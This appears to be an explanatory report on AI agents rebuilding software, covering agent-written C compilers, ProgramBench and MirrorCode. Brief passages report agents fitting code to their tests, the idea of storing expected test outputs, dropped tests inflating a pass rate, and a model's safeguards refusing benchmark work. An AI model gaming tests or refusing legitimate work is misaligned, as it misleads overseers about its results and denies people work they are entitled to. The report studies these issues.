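# Whether AI Can Reproduce Complex, Well-Tested Software

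## What does it mean to reproduce a software project?

Reproducing a software project means writing a new program that does what an existing one does. Programmers have long done this by hand, to move an ageing system to a newer language or to compete with a product whose code they could not see. Since early 2026, language models working for hours or days with little human help have reproduced compilers, databases and simulators, and have applied much the same method to processor designs. Many of the programs they reproduce come with hundreds or thousands of automated tests, which considerably affect how the work goes.

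### Programs, agents and harnesses

Programmers write source code, text in a language such as C, Python or Rust that other people can read and change. A compiler translates source code into an executable, a file of machine instructions that a computer can run but hardly anyone can read. Compilers are hard to write because a mistake in one can spread into everything it translates. In early 2026, a team of agents running Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, wrote a compiler for C. A simulator computes how another system would behave, such as a robot arm or a chip that hasn't been made yet. A hardware description is source code for a circuit. It specifies the registers that hold data and the logic between them. Engineers test it in a simulator before other software turns it into the shapes that a chip factory needs.

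A language model by itself only takes in and produces text. It becomes an agent when another program, called the harness or scaffold, lets it work in a loop. The model issues a command or edits a file, the harness carries this out on a computer and returns the output, and the model uses that output to choose its next step. For example, the research group Epoch AI runs MirrorCode, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring rule) on rebuilding programs. MirrorCode's harness gives agents a command line, a file editor and a tool that runs the tests they are allowed to see. When the record of a session grows too long for the model to take in at once, the harness condenses the earlier work so that an attempt can go on for days.

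A score reflects both the model and the harness it runs in, and the harness sometimes makes a large difference. *RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the same tasks in two harnesses in February 2026. The model passed an average of 30% of the tests in Codex CLI and 43% in OpenCode.

### Four starting points

What the AI has in front of it at the start decides what sort of problem it faces.

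When the source code is available, reproducing a project means porting it, which is rewriting it in another programming language. Li and colleagues gave agents the full code of 21 projects, ranging from a 14-line program to a 211,000-line calculator, along with an empty folder and the command that would build the result. The rules forbade calling the original program from inside the new one. The paper calls the source an "unambiguous functional specification", which seems fair because any question about what the program does has an answer somewhere in the code. The agent has to find that answer, often across many files, and express it in a language that may work differently. For example, a C program has to release memory explicitly, while Go reclaims it automatically.

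A written specification describes what the software should do but leaves out the code. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent an empty workspace, a requirements document and an "interface contract" that fixes names, arguments and error types. The agent chooses the architecture, algorithms and packaging, and has to guess at anything the document doesn't specify. One task is to write a reader for TOML, a configuration file format. The reader must let users plug in their own converter for decimal numbers. The test plugs in a converter that keeps decimals exact, then checks that 0.1 comes out as exactly 0.1. A program could meet a casual reading of this requirement and still fail the test if it stored the number in the computer's usual binary form, which cannot hold 0.1 exactly, before converting it.

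An agent that can run a program's executable but not read it rarely has to guess how the program behaves, because it can try any input and look at the output. The hard part is thinking of useful inputs to try. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) call the executable an "opaque oracle" and compare using it to questioning a product manager. Agents in ProgramBench and MirrorCode also get the program's documentation, so they know roughly which features exist, but they have no source code and no internet access. ProgramBench also sets the file's permissions so that the agent can run it but not open it, which blocks decompilers, tools that turn machine instructions back into something like source code. The agent must design the new program from scratch, in any language it chooses.

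The least an agent can start from is a user interface. In *SWE-Recreation* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the agent sees a website or an Android app only as pixels and can only point, click, swipe and type. Nobody tells it what the app is for or which parts matter. It can fail by never opening a menu, by misreading what it saw there, or by understanding a feature and then building it badly. Misreading is easy because the same change on screen might mean that the app saved something permanently or merely redrew the page. Scoring is also looser. Another language model operates the replica and grades whole workflows against a hidden checklist, ignoring layout and wording. The checklist leaves out payments, live data and anything else that one machine cannot reproduce.

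A clean-room implementation is a program written without access to the source code of the program it imitates. A famous example is Compaq's 1982 copy of the IBM BIOS, the built-in start-up software of the IBM PC. *Can coding agents relicense open source through a "clean room" implementation* (Willison, 2026) recounts how one team studied the original and wrote a specification, and a separate team built the copy from that specification. Willison calls what coding agents do a "weird version" of a clean-room implementation.

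A language model may have been trained on the source code of the project it is asked to reproduce. This became a point of dispute in March 2026 over chardet, a Python library that detects a text's character encoding. Its maintainer, Dan Blanchard, had Claude rewrite it and released the result under a more permissive licence. In a message that LWN quotes, the original author objected that the maintainers knew the old code far too well for the rewrite to count as clean-room work. Blanchard, in *chardet rewrite controversy*, conceded that Claude's training data includes chardet's source and that the model could describe part of its internals from memory. So even if a benchmark prevents an agent from opening the source code during the task, the model may still remember some of it from training.

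### What a well-tested project offers

Testing software requires knowing what the correct output is. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour, and describes the shortage of automatic oracles as the field's bottleneck. Computers can generate millions of test inputs, but a person often has to check the outputs.

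Reproduction mostly avoids this problem because the existing program, usually called the reference program, is an oracle in the strong sense that it gives the right answer for any input. Its answers are right more or less by definition, since the aim is to match it, and on that view even its bugs are part of the target. An agent building a new C compiler can likewise use an established compiler as an oracle.

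Differential testing uses such an oracle by running two programs on the same input and treating any difference in output as a bug. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes its use on C compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL and recommends it to people who need to duplicate the behaviour of an existing application. Two of McKeeman's warnings still apply. Random characters rarely got past a compiler's first stage, so he had to build generators that produced complete, valid C programs to test the later stages. Two compilers can also disagree while both are correct, because the C standard leaves some choices open.

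Differential testing checks for behavioural equivalence, which means that two programs give the same observable output for the same input, whatever their code looks like. What counts as observable depends on the test. Epoch AI requires the text a program prints, including error messages, to match exactly. ProgramBench can also check the exit code (a number that reports success or failure) and the files a program leaves behind. ProgramBench does not measure speed or memory use, so a copy could pass every test and still run much slower than the original.

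Testing cannot fully prove that two programs behave the same way. *Towards Differential Program Analysis* (2003) notes that finding an input on which two programs differ is undecidable in general, meaning that no procedure can do it for every pair of programs. A single failed test proves a difference, but tests cover only a sample of inputs, so programs that pass them all may still differ on inputs nobody tried.

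A mature project also has a test suite, a set of automatic checks that compare what the program does with what it should do. An agent can use the suite at every step, and harness designers take advantage of this. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) prints the instructions one harness gives its agent: pick a single failing test, make the smallest change that might fix it, rerun all the visible tests, and undo the change if any test that used to pass now fails. The agent therefore learns within one cycle whether an edit helped. Without tests, it might keep adding code for hours after an early mistake.

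Willison (2026), in *tldraw issue*, wrote in February that a comprehensive test suite is enough to rebuild any open-source library from scratch. His example was tldraw, a drawing library whose developers had jokingly proposed hiding their tests from AI copyists, a proposal people found easy to believe. His claim is too strong if it means a faithful copy, because any test suite leaves out a lot, but it is reasonable to expect a working first version.

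An agent that can see the tests could pass them by storing the expected outputs in a table and printing them on request, without writing a real program. Evaluators therefore score agents with hidden tests, which the agent never sees while it works. MirrorCode hides an average of 34% of its tests, and ProgramBench hides all of them.

### A small example: the calendar command

Unix and Linux systems have a command called cal that prints a calendar. Suppose an agent has to rebuild it and can run the original but not read its source code.

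The agent first runs the original program on a few recent months. The results fit the modern (Gregorian) calendar, in which every fourth year is a leap year except century years not divisible by 400. The agent codes that rule and compares its program with the original on every month from 1900 to 2100, and all 2,412 months match.

Then it tries older dates, and the outputs differ. For September 1752, the agent's version prints thirty days starting on a Friday. *Cal 9 1752* (Pal, 2004) reproduces the original's output, which puts the 1st on a Tuesday and the 2nd on a Wednesday, then skips to Thursday the 14th. Britain and its colonies dropped the eleven days in between when they gave up the older Julian calendar that year.

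So the agent adds a line that skips the 3rd to the 13th if the year is 1752. Because the line checks only the year, it removes those days from every month of 1752. In *Why does "cal 9 1752" produce incorrect results?*, Stock recalled a real version of cal with the same bug, which made January run to the 42nd. Rerunning the whole comparison catches the error, because October, November and December 1752 matched before the change and now differ. The agent then changes the condition to check the month as well.

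Nearly every month before September 1752 still starts on the wrong weekday in the copy. February 1700 has 29 days in the original but 28 in the copy, because every fourth year is a leap year in the Julian calendar. The agent now needs to use the Julian calendar through 2 September 1752 and the Gregorian calendar from the next day, 14 September. The POSIX standard for Unix-like systems requires this switch, as a developer pointed out in FreeBSD's *Bug 237259* (2019) after a user reported the strange September as a fault.

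General knowledge could have misled the agent, because Pope Gregory's reform took effect in October 1582, while cal puts the gap in 1752. A reader at Queen's University once called the 1752 gap "absolute garbage" for this reason, and McIlroy (1989) defended it in *cal program on UNIX systems is right!!*. Whoever is right, a reproduction has to match the original command, so a copy with the gap in 1582 would fail the comparison even though it would be correct for Rome.

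The cal command accepts years from 1 to 9999, which makes 119,988 months, and only one of them, September 1752, is missing days. A random sample of a thousand months would include that one less than 1% of the time. The agent can check every month in cal, but a compiler accepts any text, so nobody can check every input. It then helps enormously if someone has already written down the odd cases. The util-linux maintainers did this for cal. Their package of basic Linux commands includes a test file, *sep1752*, for that single month.

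### Two questions

AI can now easily reproduce a calendar utility. According to Epoch AI, as reported in The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, programs about that simple were the most that the leading models of a year earlier could manage. In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which announced MirrorCode in June, Epoch AI asks, "What's the largest software project AI can complete on its own?"

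When Li and colleagues tested agents running GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026, the average share of hidden tests passed fell from 91.3% on projects under 10,000 lines to 15.3% on projects over 50,000. Yet the part of cal that is hardest to guess, its handling of 1752, took only eight or nine lines in an early Unix version, according to Cross's *History of cal(1)?* (2025). We therefore also ask whether size is the right measure of what makes a project hard for an AI to reproduce.

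## How did AI agents build a C compiler, and how good was it?

Anyone who writes a new C compiler can test it on large public test suites and compare its results with those of GCC, a free compiler in development since 1987. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, published a C compiler that a team of AI agents had written. He wanted to see how large a project agents could finish without someone directing each step.

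### The stages of a compiler

A compiler works in stages, and the AI-written compilers did much better at some stages than at others. To compile the C line `return a + b;`, a compiler first parses it, splitting the text into words and symbols and arranging them in a tree, which records that the plus sign applies to `a` and `b`. A good compiler also checks that `a` and `b` can be added. The compiler then translates the tree into an intermediate representation, a simpler language that sits between C and the processor's instructions.

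The optimiser rewrites the program in that language to do the same thing with less work, for example by replacing 24 * 60 * 60 with 86400. The code generator then chooses the processor's instructions. It also decides which values to keep in registers (the few storage slots inside the processor) and which to store in slower memory.

The output is still text, called assembly. An assembler turns it into bytes and writes one object file for each source file. A linker joins the object files into a single executable. When a function in one file calls a function in another, the linker fills in the called function's address.

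### Sixteen agents in a loop

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini assigned sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler in Rust. The compiler had to be compatible with GCC, compile the Linux kernel and produce code for several types of processor. Carlini specified a few design points, such as the style of intermediate representation, and left the rest to the agents, which had no internet access.

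The core of the harness is a shell script of a few lines that starts a Claude session with a fixed prompt and starts another whenever one ends. The prompt tells the agent to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of its work, choose the next piece and continue until the compiler is perfect. One agent accidentally ended its own loop by running a command that killed every shell on its machine.

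Each session starts with no memory of the previous one, so the project's files have to hold everything the next session needs to know. Carlini told the agents to keep detailed notes on the state of the work and update them often. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code in its own container, an isolated environment. The agents shared their work through git, which records every change to a project and merges changes from several contributors.

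To claim a task, an agent added a text file to a shared folder, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`. If two agents tried to claim the same task, git accepted the first claim and the second agent had to pick another task. An agent that finished its task merged in the others' changes, uploaded its own and deleted the text file. No agent was in charge, and each usually took what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem.

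Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests and their output. Long output fills up the text a model can take in at once, so the tests printed only a few lines and saved the details to a file. The file put the word ERROR and the reason on the same line so that a text search would find both. Models also have no sense of time and will run tests for hours, so a fast option ran only 1% or 10% of them. Each agent got the same sample every time, so it could tell when an edit had broken something, but different agents got different samples. If the samples are independent, sixteen of them at 10% cover about four-fifths of the suite.

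Late in the project, new features began to break old ones. Carlini added continuous integration, which automatically tests every change before it can join the shared code. He also gave some agents standing jobs. One merged duplicate code, one made the compiler itself faster, and another worked on the speed of the programs it produced. Two more looked after the documentation and the quality of the Rust code.

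InfoQ's headline, *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost*, is about right. The agents wrote the code, but Carlini found the test suites, watched for recurring mistakes, wrote new tests to catch them, and stepped in when all the agents got stuck.

### How GCC split up the Linux kernel

For most of the project, the agents could work on separate problems. Each agent first took a different failing test. Once the compiler passed 99% of the test suite, each tried to get a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite, to compile. Work on compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, could not be divided this way, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's work.

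Carlini solved this by using GCC as an oracle for parts of the kernel. GCC and the new compiler follow the same conventions for calling functions and laying out data, so a linker can join object files from both. The harness compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the files compiled by the new compiler. If it failed, the harness could recompile some of those files with GCC and try again.

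If the kernel has 4,096 files and the new compiler gets exactly one of them wrong, the harness can find that file in 12 rounds. It first compiles 2,048 files with the new compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel fails, the bad file is among those 2,048, and if it works, the bad file is in the other half. Each further round halves the number of candidates in the same way, to 1,024, then 512, until one is left. The version of Linux that *CCC vs GCC* (2026) used to test the finished compiler has 2,844 C files, which would also take 12 rounds.

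Random selection also gave the agents different problems. If 40 of the 4,096 files were bad, a random share of 100 would contain about one bad file, so two agents with different shares would usually work on different bugs.

Halving can fail when the kernel breaks only if the new compiler compiles two particular files together. For example, each file might use slightly too much of the kernel's limited stack memory, so the kernel runs out only when the new compiler has compiled both. About half of all random splits put the two files in different halves. The kernel then works whichever half the new compiler compiles, so the search misses the bug. Testing every pair is impractical because 4,096 files make about 8.4 million pairs.

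Carlini turned to delta debugging, which also tries removing smaller groups of files. Suppose the harness splits the suspect files into quarters, and the two that cause the failure are in the first and third. If it compiles the second quarter with GCC again, the failure remains, and the search can continue with the other 3,072 files.

### Results and limits

Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens (fragments of words) and wrote 140 million, which cost just under $20,000. The compiler was 100,000 lines of Rust. It passed 99% of most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" tests, and could compile SQLite, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom. It also built a version of Linux 6.9 that starts up on x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. Carlini had given the same project to earlier models. Opus 4.5 was the first to produce a compiler that passed large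 test suites, but that compiler could not build any large real project.

The new compiler needed some help from GCC to build Linux. An x86 computer starts in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows only 32 kilobytes for the code that runs there. The new compiler's output for that code was more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC for that part. The new compiler's own assembler and linker were still buggy, and Carlini used GCC's in his demonstration. He tried hard to fix several of these shortcomings but didn't fully succeed, because new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked.

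*CCC vs GCC*, published on 8 February, found the same weakness. The new compiler compiled all 2,844 of the kernel's C files without an error. The linker then reported about 40,784 references it could not resolve, because the object files described some of the kernel's internal tables incorrectly. The test seems to have used the new compiler's own assembler for these files, which probably explains why Carlini's kernel started and this one didn't.

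Carlini also acknowledged that the compiler's output was less efficient than what GCC produces with all its optimisations switched off. *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* (2026) shows why, using a function that adds two numbers. Both numbers arrive in registers, and the code from GCC at its highest optimisation setting adds them there with one instruction. The new compiler's code first copies both to memory and loads them back.

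Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical article with real measurements, compared the two compilers on eight C programs from a standard speed benchmark. The programs lost over 70% of their performance on average with the new compiler, and one crashed every time on an Arm processor. The gap is smaller on some programs. Gnanasekaran's *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler* found that a simulator of a Turing machine (a simple theoretical computer) ran 12% faster when built with the new compiler than with unoptimised GCC.

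The most extreme figure comes from *CCC vs GCC*, where a set of 42 database operations in SQLite took 10.3 seconds with unoptimised GCC and over two hours with the new compiler, 737 times as long. Nearly all of the difference comes from one query, which took 0.047 seconds with GCC and 7,432 seconds with the new compiler. Without it, the slowdown is roughly ninefold. *CCC vs GCC* attributes the slow query to about a billion passes through a loop, each delayed by unnecessary memory accesses. This explanation is incomplete, because no processor core could complete a billion such passes in 0.047 seconds, so the GCC version must have been doing far less work. The new compiler may well have introduced a bug that made SQLite use a much slower method to reach the right answer, although nobody has traced one.

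The ordinary slowness was easier to fix. By April, a modified version of the compiler assigned values to registers in a new way. LCCC's *Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the small arithmetic, prime-finding and sorting programs it compiled took 1.0 to 1.2 times as long to run as they did with GCC's usual optimisation.

### What compiler experts found in the code

Chris Lattner, who started the compiler framework LLVM and its C compiler Clang, read the code and its history. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) calls the compiler a "competent textbook implementation", like something a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. Its overall structure was there from the first major change. He saw nothing new in the design, which uses concepts that LLVM developers would recognise at once.

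Lattner thought that parts of the design were better suited to passing the tests than to compiling C in general. He pointed to an optimiser that read assembly text when it should have been working on the intermediate representation, and a parser that handled errors badly. He also suspected that the compiler did not read the system's header files, which declare standard functions such as printf, and instead had what the tests needed hard-coded.

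That suspicion goes a bit too far. Within hours of the release, a user reported that the "Hello world" example from the project's instructions would not compile. *CCC vs GCC* reproduces the error message, which shows that the compiler had opened the standard header but could not find two headers it includes. Still, the failure on "Hello world" on an ordinary computer, from a compiler that can build Linux, suggests that it was closely fitted to one test environment.

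Derek Jones, who has written commercial compilers and a long commentary on the C standard, reviewed the compiler's code in *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (Shape of Code, 2026). He counted 106,000 lines in 351 files and found the code surprisingly well organised. The compiler handled rare features from his book, such as complex numbers and awkward rules about where a name is valid.

The compiler was much worse at rejecting faulty programs. For example, it allowed arithmetic on whole structures, which C forbids. *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* gave it six broken programs, and it caught two. The compiler silently accepted a call that passed three numbers to a function that takes two. Jones blames the training data, since most published code compiles and so contains few such errors. The choice of tests may matter as much, because SQLite and the Linux kernel are valid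 C, and making the compiler stricter doesn't help an agent compile them.

Jones also found code for a standard optimisation that computes a repeated expression only once, but the optimisation never took effect in his tests. The programs still gave the right results, so testing their output would not have caught this.

Jones doubted that the agents had worked with as little guidance as Carlini described. He calculated that if each of 351 files has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is 2.9%. But this calculation assumes a single attempt at each file, and the agents returned to files whenever a test failed. Jones suspected that the human team had specified the interfaces between the stages in detail, but he could not check because Anthropic had not released the prompts.

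### Did the compiler work beyond its tests?

Lattner concluded that the compiler would not generalise well beyond its test suite. Regehr (2026) tested a similar claim in March. John Regehr's research group makes Csmith and YARPGen, which generate random C programs for testing compilers. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) introduced Csmith and reported that every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. Some errors are therefore normal, but the new compiler made many. In an earlier trial, it had mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen.

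Regehr cut each failing YARPGen program down to a few lines and gave it to OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Codex had GCC and LLVM as references but no other guidance. One bug concerned `-8u`, the negative of an unsigned 8. Unsigned numbers in C wrap around, so the 32-bit result is 4,294,967,288, but the compiler could treat it as an ordinary −8. After 11 fixes, Regehr ran about 200,000 new programs from each generator and found no further mistranslations.

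Lattner was right about the compiler as Anthropic released it. But if the agents had built it around their tests, 11 small repairs would not have been enough. Regehr had thought the design might be unable to handle C in general. His result covers only the part of C that the two generators produce, and he expected more bugs outside it. He was impressed that the compiler existed at all, but wrote that for people who work on production compilers it "isn't even a useful prototype".

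### A second compiler for $44

In August 2026, a group at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University had agents build another C compiler in Rust, named jcc. *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes the harness, EvoX Genesis, which organises the agents as a hierarchy. A manager agent divides its objective among the project's folders and starts a new agent for each part, which can divide its own part again. When an agent returns a change, its manager checks the change against the tests and accepts it, rejects it or asks for more work. Later agents receive the accepted changes, the tests and a file in each folder that explains how that part fits with the others.

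The people running the experiment wrote the specification, chose the outside test suites and started a second phase after about 24 hours. The agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model, and up to 29 were active at once. After 123.4 hours and 1,019 recorded agent sessions, the project contained 248,989 lines of text, of which 219,676 were Rust.

The model charges came to $44.38, about 1/450 of what Carlini's compiler cost. The agents used about 4.2 billion tokens, twice as many as Carlini's, so the savings came from far cheaper tokens. An earlier jcc, which the same harness built with the model GLM 5.2, used 2.3 billion tokens and cost $763.

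The two compilers faced rather different tests.

| Test | Carlini's compiler | jcc |
|---|---|---|
| General C test suites | 99% of most suites, including GCC's torture tests | 220 of 220 in c-testsuite, 32 of 36 LLVM cases |
| Random Csmith programs | 14 of 101 mistranslated before Regehr's repairs | 93 of 100 passed after the agents' own repairs |
| SQLite | Correct results in 42 operations | Compiled and passed a fixed set of queries |
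| Other software | FFmpeg, PostgreSQL, Redis, QEMU, Doom | The compression library LZ4 |
| Linux kernel | Starts on three types of processor, with help from GCC | None reported |

On its first run of the 100 Csmith programs, jcc passed 61, failed to compile 29 and compiled 6 incorrectly. The other 4 timed out, as they did with Clang. After repairs, jcc passed 93, and the other 7 timed out under both compilers. A later version still passed all 93, which matters because Carlini's agents had struggled to add features without breaking old ones. But the agents had used these same programs to find their bugs, so the score is weaker evidence than Regehr's long run on new programs. Carlini's compiler has worked on much harder software, and jcc is not better just because it has more lines of code.

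Huang and colleagues also let agents continue from the earlier GLM version, which had passed 1,558 of 1,870 LLVM tests, and told them to finish the work and reach a 100% pass rate. The branch that switched to DeepSeek ended up passing all 1,820 of its tests. Some of this gain came from how the tests were run and counted. An audit found that 190 of the 312 original failures were correct programs that the test runner had marked wrong. The branch also dropped 50 tests, some because they were meant for a different processor and others because they used features that jcc did not support. That still leaves at least 72 tests that jcc had really failed before and later passed.

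### A compiler that compiles itself

Carlini's agents never got their assembler and linker to work reliably. In November 2026, *TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) reported that a single agent running Claude Sonnet 5 had written a compiler, assembler and linker, along with a small operating system for them to build. The project is far smaller than Carlini's. Its compiler is 3,109 lines long and handles a reduced version of C, and the agent rewrote the operating system to use only that version.

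An existing compiler built the new tools once. The new tools then compiled their own source code, and the resulting version compiled the same source code again. The agent accepted the tools only when the last two versions matched byte for byte. From then on, they needed no human-written compiler. A match doesn't prove that a compiler is correct, because a compiler that repeats the same mistake each time would also produce matching versions.

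Monperrus used the full record of the session to list 113 defects that the agent found and fixed, of which 91 were in the compiler, the assembler, and the linker with its small C library. Forty-five produced no error message. For example, the compiler read the code for a backspace as the letter b, so anyone who typed "build" in the new operating system saw "uild". A test that compared the screen with the expected text caught this defect.

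In another case, the assembler left a number out of a multiplication, so programs calculated the wrong positions for items in a list. They used the same wrong positions for writing and reading, so they appeared to work. The bug was discovered only when a program read a list that the Linux kernel had written. Compiling some of the files with GCC, as Carlini had done, would probably have exposed it sooner, because the code GCC compiled would have used the correct positions.

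## How much of a program can AI rebuild by running it without seeing its code?

Agents that rebuild other software usually have much less to check their work against than the agents that wrote C compilers. Two benchmarks from 2026, ProgramBench and MirrorCode, measure how closely agents can rebuild a wide range of programs that they can run but not read. In early results, Claude Opus 4.7 finished none of ProgramBench's 200 programs in May but had a 56% solve rate on MirrorCode in June.

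### How a ProgramBench task works

Yang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, released ProgramBench on 6 May 2026. Earlier benchmarks gave the model much of the program's design. Commit0, for example, erases the code inside the functions of existing Python libraries, and the model has to fill it in. In a June interview with Snorkel AI, John Yang recalled his colleague Kilian Lieret saying that the finished product mattered more than the implementation. The team therefore decided to test executables and ignore how the agent had written the code.

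All 200 programs are open source and run from the command line. The smallest has 212 lines of code, the median 8,635 and the largest 2.7 million. They include SQLite, FFmpeg, the PHP interpreter (PHP is a language that many websites use) and jq, which extracts data from JSON files.

Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 did most of the work of turning these projects into tasks. For each project, an agent first compiled the program. An agent with access to the source code then ran the program on many inputs and recorded the results as tests. For jq, a test might supply the data `{"a": 1}` with the instruction `.a` and require the output `1`. The agent tracked which lines of source code its tests had executed and wrote more tests to cover the rest.

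An automatic check sent back tests that were too weak, such as those that only verified that the program exited normally. The team then discarded every test that the original program didn't pass reliably or that a dummy program could pass. This left 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per program.

The agent rebuilding the program sees none of these tests. It gets the executable, the documentation, and any files it couldn't reasonably make itself, such as images. It runs in a deliberately simple harness, mini-SWE-agent, and can take up to 1,000 steps over six hours. The agent then submits its source code and a build script, and the resulting program is scored on the hidden tests. A task is fully resolved if the new program passes every test and almost resolved if it passes at least 95%.

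### The first results

Yang and colleagues gave nine models one attempt at each program, and none of the 1,800 attempts fully resolved a task. The share of tasks almost resolved was 3.0% (six programs) for Claude Opus 4.7, 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, 1.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and zero for the other six models, which included Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

The models did best on small utilities such as fzf, which searches a list as the user types. They did badly on FFmpeg, PHP and the typesetting system Typst. Largely the same programs were hard for all the models, so the difficulty probably comes more from the programs than from the quirks of any one model.

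The number of model calls and the cost per program varied widely. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 475 calls and $27.09 per program. Opus 4.7 did better with 93 calls and $3.81. GPT-5.4 averaged only 16 calls and $0.33. It usually wrote nearly all of its code in a single step, and in 39.5% of its attempts it never changed a file after creating it. GPT-5.4 couldn't get a program of several thousand lines exactly right this way, and few human programmers could.

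### The arithmetic of all-or-nothing scoring

Full resolution is a strict standard when a program must pass hundreds of tests. If a rebuilt program has the same independent chance of passing each of 770 tests, its chance of passing them all is the chance of passing one, raised to the 770th power.

| Chance of passing each test | Chance of passing all 770 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.04% |
| 99.9% | 46% |
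| 99.99% | 93% |

Going from 99% to 99.9% means a tenth as many errors and turns near-certain failure into an almost even chance of success. Scores could therefore stay at zero for a long time and then rise quickly, even if the models improved steadily.

The almost-resolved score is much easier to reach. A program can fail 38 of the 770 tests and still count as almost resolved. One with a 99% chance of passing each test would fail about 8 on average, so it would almost certainly qualify.

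The number of tests also affects the chance of passing all of them. ProgramBench has between 224 and 14,645 tests per program. If the chance of passing each test is 99.9%, the chance of passing all of them is 80% with 224 tests and less than one in a million with 14,645.

In practice, failures are correlated, because a program that lacks a feature tends to fail every test of that feature. Suppose the 770 tests fall into 77 groups of ten, and each group has a 99% chance that all its tests pass and a 1% chance that they all fail. The program still passes 99% of its tests on average, but its chance of passing them all is 46% instead of 0.04%. The simple calculation therefore underestimates the chance of a perfect score when a program's faults are concentrated in a few features, and overestimates it when the suite contains even one test that is nearly impossible to pass.

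Only 207 of the 1,800 attempts in May produced a program that passed at least 75% of its tests. Most attempts were therefore far from full resolution, and the strict threshold doesn't explain most of the failures. Yang and colleagues warn that a single failed test can point to a fundamental flaw, so the share of tests passed is only a rough measure of how much of a program works.

### Were the tasks possible?

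Some readers suspected the tests were at fault. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?*, a post from May 2026, points to seqtk, a program for handling files of biological sequences. The hidden tests for seqtk use two subcommands that the documentation doesn't mention, one of which is `kfreq`. The agent that wrote the tests could find these subcommands because it had the source code. An agent with only the executable would have to guess their names or remember them from training.

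This conflicts with the ProgramBench paper, in which Yang and colleagues audited all 200 tasks and reported no tests that used undocumented subcommands or options. They also argue that an agent can discover any behaviour the tests expect by running the same command on the original program. That is true, but it doesn't help an agent that has no reason to try that command. The post is more convincing about seqtk because it names specific subcommands, but one bad task is weak evidence about the other 199.

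A reader commenting on the post raised another worry. One task had dropped 79 tests, about 10% of its total, because the original program failed them. Dropping them was right, since a copy shouldn't have to pass tests the original fails. But if the test-writing agents wrote that many unusable tests, some of the remaining tests may be flawed in ways the filter couldn't catch.

Undiscoverable tests can prevent a task from being fully resolved, but they have less effect on the almost-resolved score, which requires passing 95% of a program's tests. They would make that score unreachable only if they made up more than 5% of the tests, and Opus 4.7 fell short of it on 97% of the programs. Full resolution has also proved possible. On 12 May, Lieret (2026) announced in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had fully resolved a task at two reasoning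 settings, writing the program in C in one attempt and in Python in the other.

Another comment asked how people would score. A low score for AI is hard to interpret without a human score for comparison. A programmer who had the executable and the manual but no tests might also miss an odd case among 770.

### What ProgramBench Vetted changed

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* applies the same idea to 50 tasks with much more checking. People choose the projects, and five models write tests in up to 15 separate attempts per program, so the suite doesn't depend on one agent's choice of what to test. Other agents look for leaks of the original code and for unfair tests, repair what they can, and try to earn points without rebuilding the program. Human reviewers handle the unclear cases and make the final decisions. The agents that attempt the tasks still run in ProgramBench's default harness.

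Vetto also removes tests that repeat one another. Suppose 400 of a program's 770 tests check its help text and error messages in slightly different ways. A copy that got only these right would pass 52% of the tests. If Vetto removed most of the repeats, the same copy would score far lower, which would better reflect how little of the program it reproduces.

Removing duplicate tests mostly makes the partial scores more meaningful. Duplicates don't affect full resolution in the same way, because a program that passes a test will also pass an exact copy of it. The checks for unfair tests matter more for full resolution, because a single bad test can prevent it.

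### How ProgramBench scores rose

In May, GPT-5.5 solved one of the benchmark's 200 tasks, or 0.5%. By September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 7%, or 14 tasks. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports this score with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points and ranks the model third out of 66. Some of the increase may come from the settings, because Yang and colleagues ran their models at the vendors' defaults, whereas Vals AI ran Fable 5.1 at maximum effort.

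Scores for the Fable models are also hard to interpret because their safeguards refuse some requests, which may then fall back to a different model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article about the earlier Fable 5, includes a chart showing a 100% fallback rate on ProgramBench. A ProgramBench score listed for Fable 5 was therefore at least partly a score for its substitute, Claude Opus 4.8. The safeguards may have misclassified the work as the kind of reverse engineering hackers do.

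Other models may have done some of the work behind Fable 5.1's 7% on ProgramBench, because Vals AI ran it with Opus 4.8 and the newer Claude Opus 5 as substitutes. On a different benchmark, SRE Bench, Fable 5.1's score fell from 22.9% to 10.7% when Vals AI counted every task that used a substitute as a failure. The 7% still shows what Anthropic's models could do together.

### MirrorCode and the gotree copy

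MirrorCode had produced encouraging results before ProgramBench appeared. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own, funded MirrorCode and developed it with Epoch AI. In April, *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented the preliminary results as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take weeks.

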